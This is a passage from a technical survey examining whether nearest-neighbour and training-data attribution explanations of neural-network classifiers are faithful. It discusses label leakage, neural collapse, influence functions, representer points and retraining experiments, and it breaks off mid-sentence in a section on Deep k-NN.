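Before measuring agreement, Kenny and Keane removed every training example that the network had misclassified, to get a clean comparison of the weighting methods. They did the same for the unweighted baseline. They report that agreement was lower when these examples stayed in, though the ranking of the methods barely changed. After the removal, every stored example's recorded label matches the network's output, and there are probably fewer examples near the decision boundary, where mistakes are common. An ordinary neighbour search would include the misclassified examples unless its designer also removed them.

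They also chose datasets on which an unweighted k-NN model did relatively badly, and split them into training and test data to challenge it. This is reasonable if the aim is to rank methods, but it means the rise from 0.911 to 0.990 isn't an estimate of the improvement to expect on a typical dataset.

A more serious doubt about the scores of exactly 1.000 is that the distance meant to recover the network's prediction may already have depended on that prediction. The networks for two-label tasks had a single output score, and the method always calculated contributions to that score. The others had a softmax output, which computes one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities. For these, the method calculated contributions only to the class the network had predicted, both for the training examples and for the test input.

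For example, suppose a network represents each house by two numbers and computes a "high" score with weights (3, −1) and a "low" score with weights (−1, 3). The new house has the representation (1.1, 1.0), so its scores are 2.3 for "high" and 1.9 for "low", and the network outputs "high". Of the two stored houses, F, at (1.0, 1.1), gets the label "low", and G, at (2.0, 0.5), gets the label "high".

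| What the search compares | Distance to F ("low") | Distance to G ("high") | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representations | 0.14 | 1.03 | F |
| Contributions, counting the new house's towards "high" | 6.08 | 2.75 | G |
| Contributions, counting the new house's towards "low" | 0.32 | 7.92 | F |
| Contributions to a single score, "high" minus "low" | 0.57 | 4.12 | F |

The new house is almost identical to F, but the search returns G because it multiplies the new house's numbers by the "high" weights and F's by the "low" weights. Given the wrong class for the new house, the search returns F instead. In the last row, the same classifier has a single output, which is one score minus the other. It labels every house as before, but the new house's nearest neighbour now has a different class from the one the classifier predicts. The form of the output layer alone can therefore make the neighbour's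 class match the prediction.

The published results fit this pattern. DeepLIFT contributions reached 1.000 on all three softmax tables and between 0.967 and 0.991 on the four tables with a single score. All five image networks had softmax outputs, and four scored above 0.997. Kenny and Keane suggested that the additional weights in a softmax layer, which the contribution techniques use, may explain the gap by separating the classes more sharply. They add that softmax may always be the better choice, even with two labels. Their explanation is compatible with the leak, because the extra weights separate the classes in the search only after someone has chosen which class's weights to apply.

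This remains a suspicion because the tables differ in many respects besides the output layer, and seven tables are too few to isolate the effect of any one difference. Using the predicted class also did not always force agreement, since another contribution technique reached only 0.983 on the thyroid data, slightly below the unweighted search. Repeating the softmax tests with the second-ranked class in place of the predicted one would help to settle this. If the neighbours' labels switched to the second-ranked class, the method would be producing the agreement.

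Using a known output to select examples that illustrate it is fine, but agreement between the examples and the output then no longer tests the distance measure. If a search is restricted to examples that the network labels "high", the neighbours it finds will match every "high" output under any distance, including a random one.

### The predicted class in newer methods

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, also search for neighbours by contributions to the predicted class. Their method divides a network's score into one contribution per feature and a remainder for interactions, and corrects for overlap between features in the network's representation. They tested the search on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, retrieving eight neighbours for each of 10,000 new images from 100,000 stored ones. The mean "purity" of the neighbours was 0.713, against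 0.654 for a plain hidden-layer search.

The paper defines purity as the share of neighbours whose recorded label matches the network's output. It attributes some low scores to misclassified images attracting neighbours from the wrongly predicted class. Such neighbours would raise purity under this definition, so the explanation makes sense only if purity was measured against the new image's true class. How to interpret the purity of 0.713 depends on which definition was used. Because the network was about 76% accurate, a search that always returned examples of the predicted class would score 1 under the stated definition and about 0.76 under the other.

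Their individual cases are easier to interpret. In one, the network labelled a picket fence "space heater" with 90% confidence. The four closest images by contribution were all space heaters, whose grids resemble the slats of the fence, whereas the four closest by plain representation included two picket fences. Caicedo and colleagues conclude that contribution neighbours can reinforce a confident error with coherent evidence, and recommend also consulting the plain neighbours. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) reports a similar contrast for misclassified digits in the Kannada script, where its neighbour selection returned examples more typical of the predicted class than an ordinary k-NN search did.

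The 2019 and 2021 experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards, and recent work on language models has mostly measured something slightly different. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) builds surrogates for four open language models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each surrogate compares the sentences of a text with a set of learned prototypes, and a linear layer turns the similarities into a label. The prototypes start as the centres of clusters of training sentences, and the display shows the real sentence nearest to each. Agreement averaged 89.58% over four text-classification tasks.

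This is lower than Kenny and Keane's figures, but they aren't directly comparable because this surrogate is not a k-NN model and its similarity measure comes mostly from a separate text encoder. The language model supplies only scores for how much each word mattered. Agreement depended far more on the task than on the choice of encoder. For Llama-3.1-8B, five encoders gave agreement between 0.970 and 0.991 on hotel reviews, and between 0.844 and 0.863 on consumer complaints. One would expect this if much of the agreement came from both models classifying easy texts correctly.

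*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) compares k-NN votes with the labels that GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B give when the same examples appear in their prompts. When the examples had mixed labels, Llama's answers followed the vote more closely than GPT-4o-mini's. These models receive the neighbours as input, whereas a classifier explained by its stored training examples does not.

### When the last step compares with class averages

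There is one known condition under which an ordinary network's last step really is a comparison of distances. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three types on seven image collections and kept training after the networks had fitted almost all the training labels. They observed four changes in the last hidden layer, which they call neural collapse:

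- The representations of all training examples of a class converge on their average.
- Measured from the overall average, the class averages become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- The output weights for each class become proportional to that class's average, again measured from the overall average.
- The network's label becomes the class whose average is nearest to the input's representation.

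The fourth change follows from the others by simple algebra. Let μ_c be the average representation of class c, and h the representation of the new input. Then

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2μ_c · h + ‖μ_c‖²

The term ‖h‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest average belongs to the class with the largest value of μ_c · h − ½‖μ_c‖². A linear output layer picks the class with the largest value of w_c · h + b_c. The two rules give the same label for every possible h if

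w_c = αμ_c + v and b_c = −½α‖μ_c‖² + t

where α is positive and α, v and t are the same for all classes. The terms v · h and t then raise every class's score equally and don't affect which is largest.

Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two changes imply the other two. For fixed representations, equally large classes and a squared-error training objective, the best output weights are W = (1/C) Mᵀ Σ⁺, where C is the number of classes, M has the class averages (measured from the overall average) as its columns, Σ describes the total spread of the representations, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. When the spread within each class is zero, Σ = (1/C) MMᵀ, and W simplifies to M⁺. If the averages also have equal lengths and equal angles between them, M⁺ is a multiple of Mᵀ, so each class's weights are a multiple of its average. A second proof covers cross-entropy, the usual training objective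 for classifiers. In the experiments, the share of test images on which the network and the nearest-average rule disagreed fell towards zero as training continued.

However, a class average is not one of the neighbours, so the nearest average and the nearest neighbour can belong to different classes. Suppose the representation is a single number, the stored "low" houses are at 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the "high" houses are at 6, 7 and 8. A new house at 4.6 is closer to the "high" average of 7 than to the "low" average of 1, so the nearest-average rule outputs "high", but its nearest neighbour is the "low" house at 4.

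If collapse were complete, this could not happen, because every stored example would sit exactly on its class average and the nearest example's label would always match the classifier's prediction. But all the examples of a class would then be equally near, so for CIFAR-10 the choice of which three to display from 5,000 photographs would be arbitrary. In real networks collapse is incomplete, and the small remaining differences between examples decide which ones appear.

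Later work shows that whether a network collapses depends on its training. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) describes a five-layer network that classified every MNIST training image correctly from the tenth pass through the data. Its measure of spread within classes fell from about 0.3 to 0.1 in the first phase of training, then stayed well above the threshold for collapse. It reached 0.0097 only in a second phase, at pass 310. Perfect accuracy on the training data therefore doesn't show that the nearest-average rule applies.

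Whether a network collapses also depends on the training algorithm. Most algorithms include weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Adam adds this pull to the gradient before rescaling it, while its variant AdamW applies the pull separately. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) covers more than 3,900 training runs and finds that, for algorithms of this family, collapse occurs only when the pull is part of the rescaled gradient, as in Adam. Someone explaining a network trained with AdamW therefore has no grounds to assume that it has collapsed.

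*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists further conditions, including classes of equal size and labels without noise, meaning that inputs with the same representation belong to the same class. Next-word prediction violates both, since some words are far more common than others and the same text can continue in many ways. Papyan and colleagues had met the first condition by equalising the class sizes in their image datasets.

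In *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) measured how well each class's output weights point towards that class's images in the representation space of a 34-layer network. The average cosine was only about 0.5 on three image collections, where 1 would mean the same direction, while class averages scored from 0.79 to 0.93. This doesn't rule out collapse, because they measured directions from zero, not from the overall average. For example, output weights of (1, 0) and a class average of (1, 1.73) have a cosine of 0.5, but they would match perfectly if directions were measured from an overall average of (0, 1.73). The low cosine does show that a class's output weights can't be read as a description of a typical member.

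Boubekki and Clemmensen also replaced the output layer with a rule that assigns each image the class of its nearest cluster centre, using five centres per class. Accuracy on a collection of 200 bird species fell only from 79.1% to 78.6%, but the new rule and the original output layer could still disagree on up to 42.3% of the images if they never misclassified the same one.

### Writing a score as a sum over training cases

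A linear score can also be expressed in terms of individual training cases without any collapse. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, fit a linear model to a network's representations by least squares, which gives

Q(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) · rᵢ

where rᵢ is the recorded outcome of training case i. The weight αᵢ(x) depends only on the representations of the training cases and of the new input.

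Suppose the representation consists of a constant and one number, and that number is 0, 1 and 2 for three stored houses. For a new house at 2, their weights are −0.17, 0.33 and 0.83. The most similar house has the largest weight, as in a neighbour explanation, but the least similar one has a negative weight, so if it had sold for more, the new house's predicted price would be lower. That house is not a precedent in the ordinary sense. Yan and colleagues accept this and treat the weights as degrees of relevance only when none is negative.

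They treat agreement with the network's decision separately. The fitted model is certain to choose the same option as the network if its best score beats the runner-up by more than twice the largest gap between its scores and the network's. This is a useful check, but we learn little about networks from the sum itself, because any least-squares model can be rewritten this way, including one fitted to raw floor areas. The sum also runs over every training case instead of a few neighbours.

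### The circularity objection

Training adjusts a network's representations until a linear layer can separate the classes. Examples that the network puts in the same class therefore tend to be close together, and a nearest-neighbour search mostly returns examples from the query's class. This makes the similarity assumption nearly true by construction under this distance, so its truth can't count as independent support for using the neighbours as explanations. An owner who asks why the network classified the house as "high" learns that it resembles other "high" houses in the respects that make the network output "high".

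Suppose someone shuffled the labels in the housing records and a large network memorised them. Its last-layer representations would still group the training houses by their shuffled labels. A new house's neighbours in that layer would mostly share the network's output for it, but they would match its true label no more often than chance. Neighbours can therefore agree with the network even when it has learned nothing about houses. Under a learned distance, the similarity assumption holds for true labels only as far as the network's learning generalises, which is measured by its accuracy on new cases.

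The objection is strongest when the model makes a mistake. When an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that a network outputs "cat", the nearest photographs by pixel distance are still dogs, which contradicts the output. In the last hidden layer, the altered photograph must lie at least |g(x)|/‖w‖ from every stored image that the network labels "dog", so its neighbours there are likely to be cats. This removes the contradiction, but the viewer now sees a dog beside three cats, which represents the network's behaviour correctly without showing why the network confuses them. Jacobsen and colleagues' composite images are a more extreme case, because each would be at distance zero from a photograph of something visibly different if distance were measured on the network's final numerical outputs.

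Kenny and Keane say their approach is closer to justifying an output than to making the system transparent. In their survey, they also say its success depends on the neighbours' relationship to the new case not being too complex, and on the user knowing enough to see that relationship. A learned distance can easily violate the first condition, because ordinary training doesn't require the network's similarities to be ones that people recognise.

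A good reply to the objection is that the grouping is still a fact about the model, and often a surprising one. The training implies that a fence labelled "space heater" will have neighbours with that label, but not that those heaters will have grids. In another of Caicedo and colleagues' cases, an image with the recorded label "rugby ball" had beach scenes as its neighbours under both distances, which led them to suspect the label. Nobody could have worked out either result just from knowing that the network separates its classes well.

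The strength of the reply depends on the layer. Neighbours found by comparing output scores share little more than the network's prediction. The label has less influence on representations at earlier layers, so a shared label there is more informative, but those neighbours also match the network's output less often, as Yadav and Chaudhuri's CIFAR-10 results show. Partly for this reason, Deep k-NN, which uses neighbours in making its predictions, looks for them at several layers.

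The grouping also doesn't show which shared feature produced it. The fence and the heaters share a repeating pattern, but they may also share a colour, a camera angle or a plain background, and Goodman's complaint about similarity applies to each of these. An engineer who suspects the pattern can blur the slats, run the network again and check whether it still predicts "space heater".

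## Whether the output depends on the neighbours shown

When the network in Caicedo and colleagues' example labelled a picket fence "space heater", the stored images nearest to the fence were heaters with similar grids. This is good evidence that the network represents the fence and the heaters alike. It doesn't show that those heaters caused the label, because the network might have given the same label without them.

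The difference between the two claims is clearest for images that the network never trained on. Software can compute a representation for any photograph, so an engineer could add pictures of heaters taken last week to the store, and the search might return them as the fence's nearest neighbours. Those pictures can't have contributed to a network whose training ended last year. Training-data attribution is the study of which examples did contribute.

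### Whether the ranking depends on the model

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares 14 ways of ranking training examples by their relevance to a new input. It uses six datasets of images, texts and tables, with both logistic regression and neural networks.

The model randomisation test uses a measure to rank all the training examples for the same input twice, once with the trained model and once with a copy that has random weights, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. If the rankings are nearly the same, they can't depend much on what the trained model learned, because the random copy has learned nothing.

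The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training example has the label that the model gave the new input, so it measures agreement at k = 1. Hanawa and colleagues also ran a subclass version. They randomly merged the original classes into two, trained a model on the merged labels, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the input. The table gives average success rates for five of the measures.

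| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw inputs | fails | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers together | fails | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | passes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | passes | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | passes | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Raw distance failed the randomisation test, with a correlation of exactly 1, because it never uses the model. Combining all the hidden layers also failed, with correlations above 0.7 on two datasets, probably because layers with random weights still keep similar inputs close together.

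Passing this test shows little. A last-layer search passes it even if the store contains last week's heaters, so a pass is evidence that the model represents the examples alike, not that they contributed. Hanawa and colleagues present the test as a minimal requirement for faithfulness. They designed the class tests to measure plausibility, reasoning that people would lose confidence in a model that called an image a cat because a similar image was a dog.

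### Why the gradient measure nearly always matches the class

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of loss gradients, which scored 0.996 on the class test. Training reduces the loss, which is low when the model gives an example's label a high probability. The gradient is the rate at which the loss on that example changes with each weight. Two examples count as similar if training on either would move the weights in nearly the same direction.

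Computing a gradient requires a label. Stored examples have recorded labels, but a new input has none, so the method uses the label that the model predicted. For logistic regression without a constant, Hanawa and colleagues show that the measure splits into two factors:

cos(gradients) = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are the two inputs, and r is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the label.

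Suppose there are two labels and the classifier gives a new house a probability of 0.8 of being "high". The predicted label is "high", so r = (−0.2, 0.2). A stored "high" house with a probability of 0.6 of being "high" has r′ = (−0.4, 0.4), and the cosine is 1. A stored "low" house with a probability of 0.3 of being "high" has r′ = (0.3, −0.3), and the cosine is −1. With two labels, the cosine is always 1 if the stored label matches the predicted label and −1 if it doesn't, whatever the probabilities are.

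If the features are never negative, as with pixel brightness or floor area, cos(x, x′) can't be negative either, so no stored "low" house can outrank a stored "high" one when the new house's output is "high". For a new house at (3, 3) with that output, a "low" house at the same point scores −1 and a "high" house at (6, 1) scores 0.81, so the search returns the "high" house. If the new house were labelled "low", the search would return the identical house instead. The search therefore always passes the class test when no feature is negative.

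The advantage is smaller with more labels. The factor can be negative only when the labels differ. Hanawa and colleagues found that the factor was also essential to the measure's success with a network trained on CIFAR-10. Kenny and Keane's near-perfect scores gave reason to suspect this kind of leak, and here it can be shown algebraically.

The subclass test is better evidence for the gradient measure. The factor cos(r, r′) alone did no better than chance there, so the score of 0.753 must come partly from the rest of the gradient. However, the gradient measure's lead over last-layer cosine is moderate, since both scores varied by about 0.2 across experiments.

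*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rejects tests based on the correct class because they don't compare a surrogate with the network's behaviour. The class test can also give a lower score to a measure that identifies contributions correctly. In the floor-area classifier with a threshold of 100, a "low" house of 90 square metres and a "high" house of 110 together set the threshold. A good measure of contribution should rank both highly for a new house of 154 square metres, but the class test counts the "low" house as a failure.

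That doesn't fully explain the influence function's score of 0.372. Hanawa and colleagues traced it to a few training images with very large gradients, which the method selected for many inputs regardless of class.

### Deleting the neighbours and retraining

Yadav and Chaudhuri tested whether a test image's nearest training images contribute to the network's output for it. They took 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found each image's nearest training images by cosine distance at the network's final layer. They then deleted the k nearest, retrained the network from scratch on the rest, and compared the new network's label and loss for that test image with the original's.

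| Neighbours deleted | Label changed, MNIST | Label changed, CIFAR-10 | Average change in loss, CIFAR-10 | Loss rose or stayed the same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% | −0.41 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% | −0.45 | 31% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% | −0.34 | 31% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% | −0.08 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% | −0.53 | 30% |

In the CIFAR-10 column, deleting a single image out of 50,000 changed about a fifth of the labels. The deleted neighbour may not account for all of these changes, because retraining changes some labels even when nothing is deleted. Yadav and Chaudhuri did not report either control that would measure this effect, retraining on the full data or retraining after deleting k random images. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), a study of image generators, uses the second kind of control, comparing the effect of deleting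 the 1,000 images that an attribution method selects with that of deleting 1,000 random ones.

The results suggest that retraining noise caused the changes. If deleting the neighbours had caused them, deleting twenty should change more labels than deleting one, but there is no such trend. Deleting helpful examples should also raise the loss, yet on CIFAR-10 the loss fell for more than two thirds of the test images. An original network that happened to be worse than a typical retrained one would produce this pattern however many neighbours were deleted.

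The number of changed labels is also suspiciously large. Whenever the label changes, either the original network or the retrained one must be wrong, so their error rates on these images add up to at least 21.2% for k = 1. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 network that was right on 94.78% of images. Two networks that accurate could disagree on at most 10.4% of images, so at least one side of the comparison was much less accurate.

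On MNIST, 0.6% to 1.0% of labels changed. Bahri and Jiang's retrained copies disagreed on more, 2.3% of labels for handwritten digits, with nothing deleted, so noise alone could account for all the MNIST changes. Their networks were different, though, so this figure can't replace a control.

For at least 99% of the MNIST images and about 77% to 81% of the CIFAR-10 images, the retrained network gave the same label without the deleted neighbours, so the label did not require them. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining training images contained enough information, which is plausible, since twenty images are only 0.4% of a CIFAR-10 class. The neighbours may still have contributed to the label. Without a control, the experiment can't separate the effect of the deletion from the effect of retraining for the other CIFAR-10 images.

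Yadav and Chaudhuri also deleted the examples that influence functions ranked highest, and found about the same effect as for neighbours. This comparison was much weaker because they used 100 test images instead of 500, froze all the weights except those of the last layer, and searched for influential examples among only 1,000 training images. The most influential image in CIFAR-10's training set had a 2% chance of being in that sample. They suggest that the restricted search may explain why the two methods gave similar results. The result doesn't show that neighbours matter as much as the truly influential examples.

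### Comparing neighbours with other deletions

Later experiments compare neighbours with better-chosen examples. The method in *Datamodels* (2022) trains many networks on random subsets of the data and records each one's output for a chosen test image. It then fits a linear formula, with a weight for each training image, that predicts the output from which training images were present. The predicted effect of deleting a group is the sum of its members' weights. On CIFAR-10, these predictions correlated at 0.96 with the actual effects of deleting groups of 10 to 1,280 images.

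The method also estimated, for each of 300 test images, a small set of training images whose deletion would make the network misclassify that test image. Retraining without the set caused the predicted misclassification for 90% of the test images. The figure was 60% for sets chosen by simpler rankings, which used distance between representations or one of two gradient-based scores.

Similarity and contribution overlapped considerably in this experiment. The training images with the largest weights consistently looked like the test image, and those with large negative weights were generally lookalikes from other classes. Near-duplicates may partly explain this. For about 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images, most annotators judged that one of the ten training images with the largest weights showed the same scene.

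The weights also depended on how much other data the networks were trained on. For some test images, near-duplicates received the largest weights when the networks were trained on a random 10% of the data, but not when they were trained on 50%. A training image therefore has no fixed contribution that a display could report.

*TRAK* (2023) includes a larger-scale comparison using CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Deleting the 400 training examples that the paper's attribution method ranked highest reduced the similarity between a target image and its caption by 0.36 on average. Deleting the 400 nearest neighbours reduced it by 0.11, less than a third as much. The neighbours did matter, because deleting 400 examples chosen by a rival method, TracIn, had no significant effect. For one image, the nearest neighbour was a polar bear with a negative score, which means that training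 on it probably made the match worse.

Some outputs do depend on very few training examples, and these need not be close to the input. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) reports that deleting a few dozen examples would have reversed many predictions, including some high-confidence ones. In one case, a single negative review was decisive, although it was only superficially similar to the text being classified.

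Another approach starts with outputs whose cause is known. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) pairs sets of training images with synthetic images that a model generated under their influence, and tests whether a similarity measure ranks those training images above random ones. Ready-made image representations performed well above chance. The paper nevertheless warns that assessing visual similarity is not the same as attributing influence, and trains a measure specifically for attribution.

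### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining a large network for every question is too expensive, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical approximation. Deleting one of n training examples reduces its weight in the average loss from 1/n to zero. An influence function calculates how the best model parameters would respond to a tiny change in that weight, and extrapolates to full deletion. If z is the deleted example and t the test input with its true label, the estimated change in the test loss is

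(1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive result means that deletion would make the model worse at t, so z was helpful.

The derivation requires training to have reached the exact minimum of a loss that is smooth and strictly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Logistic regression can meet these conditions, but neural networks generally don't. For logistic regression with labels y of +1 and −1, the estimate becomes

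(1/n) · yₜ y · sₜ s · xₜᵀ H⁻¹ x

where s is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for the training example, and sₜ is the same for the test input.

This formula shows why the nearest example need not be the most influential. Suppose a stored house very similar to the new one has a similarity term, xₜᵀ H⁻¹ x, of 3. The model already predicts its label correctly with near certainty (s = 0.01), so the house can add little more to training. A less similar house has a similarity term of 1, but the model misclassifies it (s = 0.60). The products are 0.03 and 0.60, so the less similar house has 20 times the influence.

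An example's influence also depends on the Hessian. It is greater when the example moves the parameters in a direction that adds little to the loss on other examples. Koh and Liang illustrated this with a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, the formula makes every training 7 helpful for a test 7, because pixel values are never negative, but many training 7s were actually harmful. The cosine of loss gradients also omits H⁻¹, so it too counts every training 7 as helpful. Treating same-class examples this way guarantees that it passes the class test, but is a mistake when measuring influence.

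To check their estimates, Koh and Liang chose a misclassified digit and deleted the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence one at a time, retraining after each deletion. For logistic regression, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a convolutional network, they tested 100 images and resumed training from the finished weights instead of starting again. This removes the noise from new starting weights, but the deleted image had already helped shape the finished weights.

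Neighbour explanations usually show several examples, and the effect of deleting several at once is harder to estimate. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out that deleting a group can change the best parameters a lot, so an approximation designed for tiny changes may be poor. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* adds a second-order correction, which improved the estimates for linear models.

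### Writing the output as a sum over training examples

Other methods split a network's score into one term per training example. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove that

score(x) = Σ αᵢ · (fᵢ · f), with αᵢ = −(1/2λn) · ∂L/∂score(xᵢ)

where f is the last-hidden-layer representation of the new input and fᵢ that of training example i. The theorem requires the training objective to include a penalty of λ times the squared size of the last-layer weights, with λ above zero. Training must also have reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. There, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the examples. The last-layer weights therefore equal Σ αᵢfᵢ, and multiplying both sides by f gives the formula.

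Each term is a weight multiplied by a similarity. With two labels and the usual loss, the weight for the "high" score is proportional to 1 − p for a "high" house and to −p for a "low" one, where p is that house's predicted probability of "high". Suppose a new house has the representation (2, 1) and the network's score is 1.5f₁ + 0.8f₂. The table shows three of the many stored houses and omits the common factor 1/(2λn).

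| Stored house | Recorded label | p | Distance to (2, 1) | Weight | fᵢ · f | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.1) | high | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5.1 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0.5) | low | 0.87 | 1.12 | −0.87 | 2.5 | −2.17 |
| (1, −1) | high | 0.67 | 2.24 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The nearest house has the smallest term because the network fits it almost perfectly. The largest term belongs to a "low" house that the network misclassifies, and this term counts against the output "high".

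These negative terms can be informative. Yeh and colleagues examined a network that misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the strongest negative examples for all 12. They showed antelopes but were labelled as other animals, such as zebra and elephant, and training on them had apparently made the network less likely to output "antelope". An ordinary neighbour display for the wrong output "deer" would probably have shown deer instead.

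Most existing networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, so Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with the penalty to reproduce the original network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, the refitted outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. However, the refit uses the network's outputs as targets instead of the recorded labels, so its weight for each example describes how that example constrains the refitted layer, not how the example's label affected the original network's training.

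Even when the sum is exact, a term doesn't measure the effect of deleting its example. Suppose a model with one weight w minimises the total squared error plus 0.1w², and is fitted to two identical houses with feature value 1 and target value 1. The fitted score for either house is 0.952, the sum of a 0.476 term from each. Deleting one house and refitting the model lowers the score only to 0.909, because the other house's term rises from 0.476 to 0.909.

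### Gradient descent as a kernel machine

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extends the idea from the last layer to the whole network. A kernel machine is a model that stores training examples and adds up their similarities to a new input, each multiplied by a weight. Domingos proves that a network trained by gradient descent approaches the form

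y(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

as the size of the training steps goes to zero. Here b is the network's output for x before training, and ∇y is the gradient of the output with respect to the network's weights. The integral runs over the path that the weights took during training. The proof follows the output at x through training. Each small step changes it by a sum of one amount per training example, and these amounts add up to the final formula.

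Domingos argues that this reveals the right space in which to look for similar training examples, rather than relying on ordinary distance between inputs. Similarity in this space can be very different from closeness between inputs. For a linear score, the gradient is the input, so K is proportional to the dot product x · xᵢ. For a new house at (3, 3), an identical stored house has a dot product of 18 and a house at (6, 6) has 36, so the larger house counts as twice as similar as the identical one.

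The theorem shows less similarity between networks and k-NN models than its title suggests. In an ordinary kernel machine each example has one fixed weight, but here, as Domingos acknowledges, aᵢ and b depend on the new input x. The sum covers every training example, and nothing in the theorem implies that a few of them dominate it. The proof covers plain and stochastic gradient descent, and Domingos leaves other variants as an open problem.

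Engel and colleagues build a surrogate that is a true kernel machine, with fixed weights:

score for class c = Σ W_{c,i} κ(x, xᵢ) + b_c

The similarity κ is computed from gradients taken at the end of training and scaled so that identical inputs have a similarity of 1, and the weights W are then fitted to the training labels. The contribution of example i to class c is W_{c,i} κ(x, xᵢ) plus an equal share of b_c. An example with a large weight can therefore outrank a more similar one, as in the other sums.

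To test the surrogate, Engel and colleagues rank the test inputs by the probability it gives the correct class and compare this ranking with the network's. They also measure how often both misclassify the same input as the same class. These are much better tests than comparing accuracies, and they found the best surrogates consistently correlated with the networks. But the surrogate is a second model with its own weights, so a close match doesn't show that the network depended on the training examples in the same proportions as the surrogate does. To test that, Engel and colleagues use poisoned data, where they know which training examples caused the behaviour, and check how well the attributions identify those examples.

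### Retrieved training data in language models

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that can display passages from its training data alongside its output. Under the heading "Similarity not causation", they say they require only that the model represents these passages similarly to its output. They don't claim that the passages influenced the output, because they consider influence functions intractable to compute at this scale.

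This distinction is right, but the system doesn't fully support even the weaker claim. Madsen and colleagues write that such similarity scores are meaningful if they reflect the model's own representation. However, their index contains about 11 billion passages represented by a different model, and a small additional network converts Steerling's representation of its output into that model's format before the search. The passages are therefore similar for Steerling only to the extent that this conversion preserves its similarities. The search finds a passage's own entry among the top ten results in 96.8% of cases, but this didn't test the conversion because the queries were passages from the index itself.

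Madsen and colleagues also call their retrieval a scalable proxy for influence. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) gives reason to doubt that similarity can serve as such a proxy. Schoenegger and Roth applied 12 attribution methods to seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, representations from separate models, or shared words. For each model and task, the two researchers compared the methods' scores for 1,000 training documents.

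Rankings from gradients correlated negligibly with those from separate models' representations, the kind that Steerling's index stores. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for shared words and separate representations. They conclude that methods from different families are not reliable proxies for each other.

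Even the higher accuracies can occur when the two methods disagree, because the test learns separately for each input whether a higher score under one method goes with a higher or a lower score under the other. An accuracy of 75% can mean that the methods order three quarters of the pairs in opposite ways. This may explain why plain gradients predicted the pairwise choices of an influence function well but had almost no correlation with its rankings on average, a result that Schoenegger and Roth find puzzling. Strong positive and negative correlations on different inputs would cancel out in the average.

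The study didn't retrain any models without the selected documents, so it can't show which family measures contribution correctly. It does show that the choice of family largely determines which documents appear. If an engineer uses a fast neighbour search to shortlist records for a slower gradient-based analysis, the shortlist may therefore leave out the faulty record.

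## Letting the neighbours make the prediction

An engineer who wants neighbours that really explain an output can replace the network's last step with a k-NN model. The network still computes a representation of each house, but the label comes from a vote among the nearest stored examples. The neighbours shown as the explanation are then the ones that determined the label. This meets Dodge's objection that neighbour explanations imply a structure the classifier lacks, because the new classifier has that structure.

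### A vote at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, leave the training of the network unchanged and replace only the way it classifies new inputs. After training, they store every training example's representation at every layer. For a new input, the method finds the k stored examples with the most similar representations at each layer, measured by the angle between vectors, and collects their recorded labels. For each possible label j it then counts the neighbours that disagree:

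α(x, j) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

To judge whether a count is high, the method compares it with counts for a calibration set, a few hundred labelled examples that the network did not train on. Each calibration example has its own count, calculated for its true label, and

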